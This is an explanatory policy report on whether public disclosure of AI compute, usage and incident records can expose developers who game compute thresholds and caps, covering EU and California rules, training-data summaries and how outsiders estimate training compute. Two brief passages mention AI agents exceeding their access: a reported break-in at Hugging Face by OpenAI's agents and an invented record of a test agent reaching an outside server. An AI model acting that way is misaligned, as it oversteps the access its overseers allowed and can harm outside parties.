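# Public disclosure of AI compute, usage and incident records as a check on gaming

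## What are these records, and what would it mean to game them?

Companies that build large AI models record how much computation went into training each model, what their chips do from day to day, how many people use the product, and what went wrong. European and Californian law now attaches duties to models whose training took more than a set amount of computation, and in the autumn of 2026 researchers and companies were arguing over limits on how much of its computing a company may use to make AI more capable. Companies mostly supply these figures themselves. Public disclosure is one proposed check. Companies would publish the records, and researchers, journalists and competitors could look for a firm that stays within its limit only on paper.

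On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's rules, and that some took far fewer. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, that AI laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons, and that McCandlish conceded that publishing this one had a downside. He wasn't asking for an exemption. Anthropic had been recommending since June that the threshold drop tenfold, to 10^25, and he expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, so there is no special reason to distrust him. But if a developer with more to gain announced that its new model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, outsiders would currently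 have little to check the claim against.

An outsider could check little in an announcement as bare as McCandlish's, which named no model and gave no exact figure. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, passed on a clarification that the count includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, tried to work out which models the word "most" leaves out. His informed guess was that the Mythos and Fable models and Opus 5.5 were probably above the line, and Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably below it. To dispute McCandlish's claim, he would need the number of chips, the hours they ran, the rate at which they worked, and a list of what Anthropic had counted.

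### Units and limits

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, executes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week. At that rate, a total of 10^26 FLOP takes about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 53,000 A100s running for ten weeks. In practice it takes longer, because real training runs fall short of the rated speed.

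Companies more often log chip time than operations. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, and the same job comes to about 89 million A100 GPU-hours. Newer chips perform more operations per hour, so anyone adding up hours from different chips has to convert them to a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, named after a later Nvidia chip. The choice of conversion rate already gives a company a little room to game its total.

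A threshold is a number above which duties begin. Crossing it is legal, and Heim and Koessler want it to serve only as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. A cap is a number that a company may not exceed. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) discusses a 15% cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning work that makes its AI more capable. Caps will probably attract more determined gaming, because a developer just over a cap has broken a rule or a promise, while one just over a threshold only has more testing and reporting to do.

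### Three kinds of record

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the website version of the same proposal, includes a mock-up of the log that a company would keep, with invented rows. One row is a compute record, in which a user called "mchen" runs a research job on GB200 chips for 96,000 GPU-hours, with a training script and a dataset named "web-mix-v9". Another is a usage record, in which a customer uses an access key to send work to a model called "m5", which processes 41 million tokens (fragments of words) on Google's TPU chips. Usage records also include user counts and electricity consumption.

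An incident record is a report of harm, a near miss or unauthorised behaviour by an AI system. An invented entry might read: "02:10, test agent reached an outside server through a misconfigured proxy; on-call engineer ended the session at 02:31; no customer data involved." Incident records can depend on compute records, because a rule may require incident reports only for models above a compute threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform in July 2026, because they relied solely on the 10^26 threshold.

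All of these sample entries are raw records, which a person or a program makes when the event happens. Few outsiders will see one. Companies usually publish a total or a narrative instead, and the differences greatly affect what a reader can test.

A reader who has the raw row can ask whether 96,000 hours on that chip could yield the number of operations claimed, and whether the label "research" fits the script that ran. With only a total, she can mostly just check the addition and compare figures over time. In Dean and Larsen's example of a published total, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. These add up to 98%. The other 2% appears to be customer traffic on which the company later trains its models, and the proposal's preview image counts it as capabilities research,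 bringing that share to 66%. A careful reader can therefore question whether the 2% counts as research, but she can't determine from the totals whether the 2% is right. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is a real publication of this type. It includes figures on how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators the access to monitor them.

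Outsiders can test even less in a narrative. They can check "most of the Claude models we released this year" against little except the company's other statements. The same holds for incidents. If a record gives the time of an incident as 02:10, the owner of the outside server can check it against his own logs, but he can't use them to check "four incidents this quarter" or "we contained the problem promptly".

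### Gaming

Gaming a limit means complying with its wording while defeating its purpose. A developer can do this by changing the activity, relabelling it, or choosing a convenient way to count it.

Changing the activity means doing different work so that the reported number stays low and is still accurate. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a hypothetical developer whose Model A is below the threshold and who wants a better model. Training a larger Model B from scratch would exceed the threshold. The developer can instead use the extra compute to fine-tune Model A, that is, train it further on specially chosen data, and stay below the threshold if the rule doesn't count fine-tuning. A developer can also shift computation from training to the point when the model answers questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using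 100 to 1,000 times more compute at that point usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Within limits, a developer could therefore match a model trained with 10^27 operations using one trained with 10^25.

The same thing can happen to limits that aren't based on operation counts. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text after its first stage of training (lower is better, and "loss" is the same idea on another scale). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, objected that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict every Z in the test text badly and so look less capable than it is. There is already a more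 practical way around such a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. In his figures, which IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* relays, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first and given developers good reason to shift their effort into reinforcement learning.

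Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are fairly hard to get around. For a given design and training method, less compute means a less capable model and therefore less risk, and they regard gains in efficiency as gradual technical progress, not evasion. That last point seems right about motive, since a developer that found a more efficient way to train would have used it anyway. But McCandlish says that some of the models under 10^26 pushed the frontier of capabilities, so the threshold no longer covers all the models it was meant to cover. The log of a developer that simply became more efficient may also look exactly like the log of one that redesigned its training to stay under the threshold. Outsiders can hope to show that a threshold no longer works, which is easier than showing that a developer intended to evade it.

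Relabelling means reporting the same work under a different category. Dean and Larsen's mock log has a row in which a user "rlopez" spends 12,400 GPU-hours on a script called "evals.py" with data called "rl-envs-v2". This could be a safety test or preparation for the next round of reinforcement learning, and a reader can't tell which from the file name. Under a cap on capabilities research, the label determines whether those hours count towards the cap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore ask for a definition that holds up even when companies "adjust or reframe their activities", and they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that is. They note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. However, a company would then get no credit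 for moving compute to safety work. The same problem arises for thresholds. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to exempt work that only reduces risk to society, so as not to discourage it, but they require the developer to justify each exemption in a form that others can audit.

The total also depends on what is counted. Suppose the developer's 9 × 10^25 covers only the final large training run. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually adds around 1%, and up to about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Adding 14% brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Both figures are true. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run, while the EU's rule also includes fine-tuning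 and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler recommend leaving fine-tuning out, partly because later developers repeat it many times on the same model. They add that the exact method of measuring the main run isn't critical when training compute grows fourfold every year. That is fair for a model far above the threshold, but for a model close to it, the method determines whether it is over.

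Casper and colleagues cite the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, as a real example. The budget leaves out the cost of training a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation.

A gamed record contains every entry that the rule requires, and every entry is accurate. If mchen's job took 96,000 GPU-hours and the log shows 9,600, somebody has lied. If the job never enters the log, that is omission. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats omission, in the form of forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors, as the basic attack on almost any limit. The border between omission and gaming is not always sharp. Work on a partner's chips is an omission if the rule covers those chips; otherwise it is gaming. Dean and Larsen also distinguish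 deception by executives from what they call Goodharting, which is serving the measure at the expense of the thing it should track. They suggest that each report explicitly state that the company is not using outside compute or misclassifying research. A company that was gaming the limit would then have to either stop or lie, and existing law can punish the lie.

### What a successful challenge needs

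The record is useful to the stranger who doubts the figure of 9 × 10^25 only if three conditions hold.

The record has to cover everything relevant, since even a flawless log of one data centre proves little if the developer also uses another. For a training claim, Casper and colleagues would include the teacher model in a distillation, the making of the dataset, abandoned branches of the training run and services bought from others. They leave out free, openly available resources unless the developer itself released them shortly before the project began. Without that exception, a developer could publish a half-trained model and then build on it without counting the compute already used.

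The record also has to be detailed enough for a reader to recompute the claim. Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report that gives each activity's purpose, the calculation, the reasons for any estimate or exemption, and the resulting figure. Some estimates are unavoidable, since a developer that buys answers from another company's closed model won't know how much compute they took. Itemising works best against convenient counting, because a reader who dislikes the developer's counting rule can add up the items under her own. It helps somewhat against relabelling, if the developer describes each activity honestly. It does almost nothing against a changed activity, because a developer that moved computation from training to answering can publish every row and still have a total below the threshold.

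There also has to be evidence that the company doesn't control, because a record can be complete, detailed and consistent but still false. Heim and Koessler point to the firms that rent out computing, which could confirm how much a customer used without revealing its secrets. Casper and colleagues would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that each can expose errors in the other. When a developer buys answers from outside, the compute is unknown, but there is an invoice. For an incident, the evidence may be the logs of whoever was affected.

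Even then she has only found a discrepancy. Someone must be able to act on it, such as a regulator who can demand the underlying logs, an investor who can sue, or a competitor who can withdraw from a mutual pledge. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to make disclosures through a channel that carries penalties for misreporting, at first the safety framework that California requires of large developers and later their financial filings. Nesov's guess about Opus 5.5 appeared in a comment thread, where Anthropic has no duty to answer it.

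## What must AI developers publish today, and who sees the rest?

Suppose the developer that claims 9 × 10^25 operations offers its model in both Europe and California. The figure is nine times the European threshold of 10^25, so the developer would have to report the model to the European Commission, which has no duty to pass the figure on. California's frontier law would require nothing for that model because the figure is below the state's threshold. Neither law would help an outsider check the figure.

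### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sorts models partly by training compute. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) describes systemic risk as a possible significant impact on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold.

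The European Commission's *Article 52*, the text of the law, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that it will. A company planning a run far above 10^25 therefore has to notify the Commission before training ends. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The developer may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify an unreported model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

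Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced that enforcement had begun, mentions no list. Even a list of names would be useful, because it would show which side of 10^25 each developer had placed its models on, apart from any that the Commission had added on other grounds. It wouldn't help with the 9 × 10^25 claim, since a model at 9 × 10^25 and one at 9 × 10^26 would both be on it.

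Annex XI to the Act requires developers to record the exact training compute in their technical documentation, along with training time and energy consumption. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, can demand this documentation. Companies that build products on the model receive separate information about its capabilities and limits. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that some open-source models are exempt from parts of the documentation duty, but not those with systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must also document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, but the Act doesn't require them to publish those reports.

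Every developer of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of the content used for training. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these obligations on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Rules adopted in July let the Commission examine models through their programming interfaces and source code. The same rules protect confidential information, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026). The Commission calls private technical dialogues with developers its "first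 tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Outsiders can easily send information to the Commission, which runs a complaint tool for the public, a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI companies, and a channel for businesses that build on the models. It promises to keep submissions confidential. A researcher who found something odd could report it to officials who hold the developer's file, but wouldn't learn what the file contains.

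### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general model) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue are classed as "large" and have extra duties.

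Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says its framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI and loss of control, as well as how it protects model weights and responds to incidents. A developer also publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. A developer may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages if it explains why and keeps the full version for five years. It doesn't have to state how many computing operations the training took.

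Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to the statute's text on the legal-research site Counsel Stack, a report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law encourages but doesn't require reports about models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report, but this section doesn't require it to.

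These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist can't obtain one through a public records request. The office or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Large developers also submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. Members of the public may report incidents too, but the office is required to review only those reports that come from developers.

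Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the office to write an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, so even an anonymous description of an incident could easily reveal which company was involved. I would be surprised if the office published much more than counts and broad categories.

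New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect the same day, has similar rules. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state, in this case within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Illinois legislators considered regulating frontier developers in SB 315.

The federal government used to collect compute figures. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the order also covered companies hosting computing clusters above 10^20 operations per second. In principle, the hosts' reports gave officials a second source to compare with the developer's account. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.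 Ansari regards the order as proof that the government can administer such reporting, though nobody had tested whether the figures would be accurate when a company had reason to misstate them.

### Where each record goes

| Record | Rule | Recipient | Level of detail | Maximum penalty for misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Commission | Enough to show that the model meets the condition | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
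| List of systemic-risk models | EU AI Act | Public; unclear whether published | Names, subject to trade secrets | None; the duty is the Commission's |
| Technical documentation | EU AI Act | AI Office on request; a separate version for companies building on the model | Includes training compute, time and energy | As for the notice |
| Summary of training content | EU AI Act | Public | Size bands and descriptions of sources | As for the notice |
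| Serious incidents | EU AI Act | Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | Account of the incident and corrective measures | As for the notice |
| Risk framework; report on each new model | California SB 53 | Public, with redactions | Narrative and summaries of assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Critical safety incidents | California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use or not | As for the framework |
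| Risks from internal use of models | California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services only | Summaries of assessments | As for the framework |
| Safety protocol; incidents | New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Public for the protocol; the state for incidents | Narrative; incident description | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Division of compute between research and customers; logs of individual jobs | None of these laws | Nobody outside, unless the company volunteers it | – | None under these laws |

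AI developers give governments figures and incident reports, while the public mostly gets written descriptions of policies, methods and data. Developers don't have to tell anyone how they divide their compute, although a cap on capabilities research would depend on that record. A company that publishes it voluntarily, as Anthropic did in September 2026, chooses what to count and when to stop publishing.

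The law penalises false statements, including some that companies make to the public. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own framework. But a false statement can be penalised only if somebody notices it. The public can't check the notifications that developers send to officials because it never sees them, and the officials largely depend on the developer for information as well. Ansari found in April 2026 that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on self-reported compute and had no independent technical means of checking it. The Commission's new powers narrow that gap somewhat, although access to a finished model mainly lets officials test what it can do.

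### Does a duty to publish produce records?

The European summary of training content is the best test of mandatory disclosure so far, because the rule is explicit, there is an official template, and outsiders have graded the results. The summary covers data rather than compute, but developers have similar incentives to withhold details, because competitors and people with grounds to sue would like to see them.

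Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by January 2026 and found five. They divided the template into 242 small checks, counting the provider's name and contact details separately, for example. They gave each check 1, 0.5 or 0 points, then averaged the points, weighting each check by importance, to produce two scores. The transparency score measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measured whether a reader could access and understand it. One evaluator scored each summary and another checked the scores.

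Apertus, a family of models from a Swiss public initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the Polish project Bielik, and Bria, an image model trained on licensed data, scored between 71% and 95% on the two measures. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its file lacked entire sections, and Microsoft responded to the template's yes-or-no question about data sources by writing that it follows the law on personal information. Microsoft hadn't labelled the file as the required summary, so the scores may be low partly because the researchers assessed the wrong document. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

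This was still the case in March, seven months after the duty began. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort et al., 2026) suggested that the companies were exploiting the year in which the duty existed but the Commission could not enforce it. An AI Office official told Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, that some smaller providers had been forthcoming and larger ones had been hesitant. OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published short passages about training data with their models, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged these to be far less detailed than the template requires.

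Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can fill in the form, rich companies can too. They are plainly right about the effort, but the main burden is what a developer has to reveal. An open project that already publishes its data reveals nothing new by listing it, and Bria had little to disclose because its data was licensed. A company that scraped much of the web has to give a list of its sources to competitors and to rightsholders' lawyers.

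The leading developers started to publish as enforcement approached. In July 2026, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* covered summaries for 11 models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The lab, where two of the study's authors work, keeps a running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which listed 80 summaries in early December, 64 of them graded.

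In between, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, went to companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks. Mondaq puts this second group at more than 30, whereas Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that number for all recipients. The Commission did not name any recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission was still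 reviewing the replies, and Arab 48 stressed that the requests did not establish a breach.

The sequence suggests that the prospect of fines led developers to publish summaries when the legal duty alone had not. Chinese developers are the clearest case. In early August the lab could find a summary from only one, MiniMax, but by December it had also graded Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Part of the rise has nothing to do with enforcement, because developers kept releasing new models and the searchers got better at finding documents, some of which were on obscure help pages. The number of models without a required summary also rose, from 20 in August to 46 in December, and the share of summaries the lab could find stayed at roughly two-thirds. These counts are preliminary, and one summary can cover several models. The December list of missing summaries included GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI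 had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna.

Enforcement did much less for the quality of the summaries. By December, six had an A or A+ for transparency, but none of those came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or xAI, whose best grade was C+. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got D+ for usefulness. The lab had noted the reasons in August. Most developers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not the version they had used, so nobody can look up which pages were in it. No provider had named specific sites in the template's field for the most relevant websites crawled. Phrases such as "may use" left it unclear whether a company had taken a given step with a given model.

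A poor grade doesn't prove a breach, though. The lab counts optional fields as mandatory to reward developers who fill them in. The Act calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope but not technically detailed, and the template accepts very wide ranges. A good grade has limits too, because graders who have never seen the training data can judge how well a form is filled in, but hardly whether the answers are true. Companies with something to protect will probably be as vague as a rule allows. A separate law in California requires a "high-level summary" of training data, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that kept close to that wording.

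OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a representative example of what developers now publish under the duty. OpenAI dated it 2 September, the day before the model went on the European market. The form has no field for compute, and a reader trying to estimate it from the amount of text gets only a lower bound, because OpenAI ticked the top band, "More than 10 trillion tokens", which has no upper limit. In the field for the main websites crawled, OpenAI listed categories such as "legal and government resources". It gave the collection period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026.

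In one answer that bears on the compute count, OpenAI stated that it had generated synthetic training data with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as well as with specialised internal and third-party models. The EU's count includes the generation of synthetic data, so a reader of the summary has reason to ask whether OpenAI's figure for Astra includes it. However, only the authorities can demand the file that contains the figure.

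## Can outsiders tell whether a model crossed a training-compute threshold?

Outsiders can sometimes tell, if the developer publishes a few technical figures and the model is well above or below the threshold. The two standard ways to estimate training compute are from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published enough about its V3 model for a reader to try both. The leading American developers publish much less, and an expert's guess about their models can easily be wrong by a factor of four.

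### Two estimates for DeepSeek-V3

The estimate from architecture is a simple multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token of text, the model multiplies each parameter it uses by an input and adds the result to a sum, which is two operations per parameter. The training program then uses about four more to work out how to change each parameter to improve the prediction.

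The estimate counts only active parameters, meaning those that help to process a given token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks, so only 37 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place V3 far above the European threshold of 10^25.

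The estimate from hardware needs four numbers:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice. They fall short of that speed because they lose time waiting for data from memory and from one another. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, for pre-training, the first and longest stage. It used the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, which can perform about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.6 × 10^24 operations. If they performed 3.3 × 10^24, their utilisation was about 34%, which is ordinary for a large training run.

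DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which chips of that generation process about twice as fast. Measured against the chips' peak FP8 speed, utilisation was only about 17%. Neither percentage is wrong, but a reader who knew only the chip-hours and had to guess both the number format and the utilisation could easily misestimate the compute by a factor of two.

### What the agreement proves

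The two estimates agree because the reader chose the utilisation that makes them agree, so the test is whether that utilisation is believable. If DeepSeek had claimed 500,000 GPU-hours for the same model and the same text, the chips would have had to run at more than 180% of their 16-bit peak, which is impossible, or 91% of their 8-bit peak, which is very nearly impossible. The check can therefore catch a careless lie, but a developer that halved both its reported tokens and its reported hours would pass, because it would show half the compute at the same utilisation.

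Other figures in the technical report also match. DeepSeek says that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours. These figures are probably one measurement expressed in several ways, in which case their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is consistent.

DeepSeek released the model, so anyone can download it, count the parameters and see how many blocks each token passes through. But readers have to rely on DeepSeek's own figures for the number of training tokens and the training hours.

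The agreement also can't show that the figures cover everything. DeepSeek says they include only the official training of V3 and leave out earlier research and trial experiments. The reported total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, including 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. At the same rate of computation per GPU-hour, that raises the estimate to 3.4 × 10^24 operations. The report's appendices discuss tests of low-precision training and two versions of a 16-billion-parameter model, so readers can tell that some of the excluded work took place, but not how much compute it took.

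V3 would have crossed 10^25 operations only if DeepSeek had left a large amount of compute out of its report. Reaching that threshold at the same rate would take about 8.1 million GPU-hours, which is 5.3 million more than DeepSeek reported, or another three and a half months on the same cluster. DeepSeek could have used that much on related work, but different assumptions about utilisation or fine-tuning compute wouldn't account for the difference.

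Suppose a developer claims that it used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model, just under California's threshold of 10^26, and publishes a log showing 80 million GPU-hours on chips like DeepSeek's. The total would be 8.9 × 10^25 at 31% utilisation and 1.01 × 10^26 at 35%. An outsider can't tell which utilisation is correct, so the log doesn't establish whether the model crossed the threshold. Architecture figures would be more useful, because 300 billion active parameters and 50 trillion training tokens give 9 × 10^25 without an estimate of utilisation. But if the model is closed, an outsider can't count its parameters either.

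### The Claude models under 10^26

McCandlish's statement about the Claude models contained none of these inputs. IT之家 reports that he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, but he acknowledged that the company can't see other developers' training figures, so even a well-informed competitor is guessing about its rivals.

The statement became less clear as people repeated it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese AI news outlet, described the figure as the compute for a single training run. The clarification that the figure includes post-training came later, on social media. A reader who saw only this report could reasonably have assumed that the figure covered pre-training alone.

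Nesov's comment under backslashN's post shows how outsiders can estimate a model's training compute. He starts from what Anthropic charges customers and the profit margin it probably earns, because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations in FP8. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that gives 3.0 × 10^26.

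After McCandlish's statement, Nesov revised almost every part of his estimate. He now guesses that the model has 450 billion active parameters and was trained on 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which would take 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. To reconcile the smaller model with the same prices, he assumes that the chips serving customers run less efficiently than he had thought. He also assumes that Anthropic trained in a 16-bit format instead of FP8, and he cuts his hardware estimate from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

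Both of Nesov's estimates fit the public evidence about prices reasonably well, but one is three times over California's threshold and the other is under it. He lowered his estimate because Anthropic told him to expect a lower number, so the new one can't be used to test Anthropic's claim. Estimates of how many chips a company owns don't help much, since they set only a loose upper limit on the compute used in any single run.

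Politicians and their advisers use such numbers too. On 30 November 2026, four days before McCandlish's statement, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations associated with leading models. If McCandlish is right, 10^27 is more than ten times too high for most of the Claude models released in 2026. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, used 3 × 10^26. He expects about 1.5 × 10^27 only from a bigger model whose pre-training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. Sacks may have been wrong, or he may have meant another company's models or models still in training. Outsiders can't tell which without published totals.

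In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to sensitive internal data for a review of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that full publication would expose commercial secrets and help competitors move faster. A detailed compute record would raise the same objection because it would reveal the ratio of tokens to parameters, which is part of the training recipe.

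### What perplexity adds

In late 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic published perplexity figures for their models at the end of pre-training. To calculate log-perplexity, or loss, a tester gives the model a text that was not in its training data and records the probability it assigns to each correct next token. She then averages the logarithms of these probabilities and removes the minus sign. A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, using natural logarithms.

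Pachocki published OpenAI's values for a pretraining metric on 22 November, as part of his proposal for common limits. The test text was a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. These models typically assigned the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects more new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the model would be right about half the time.

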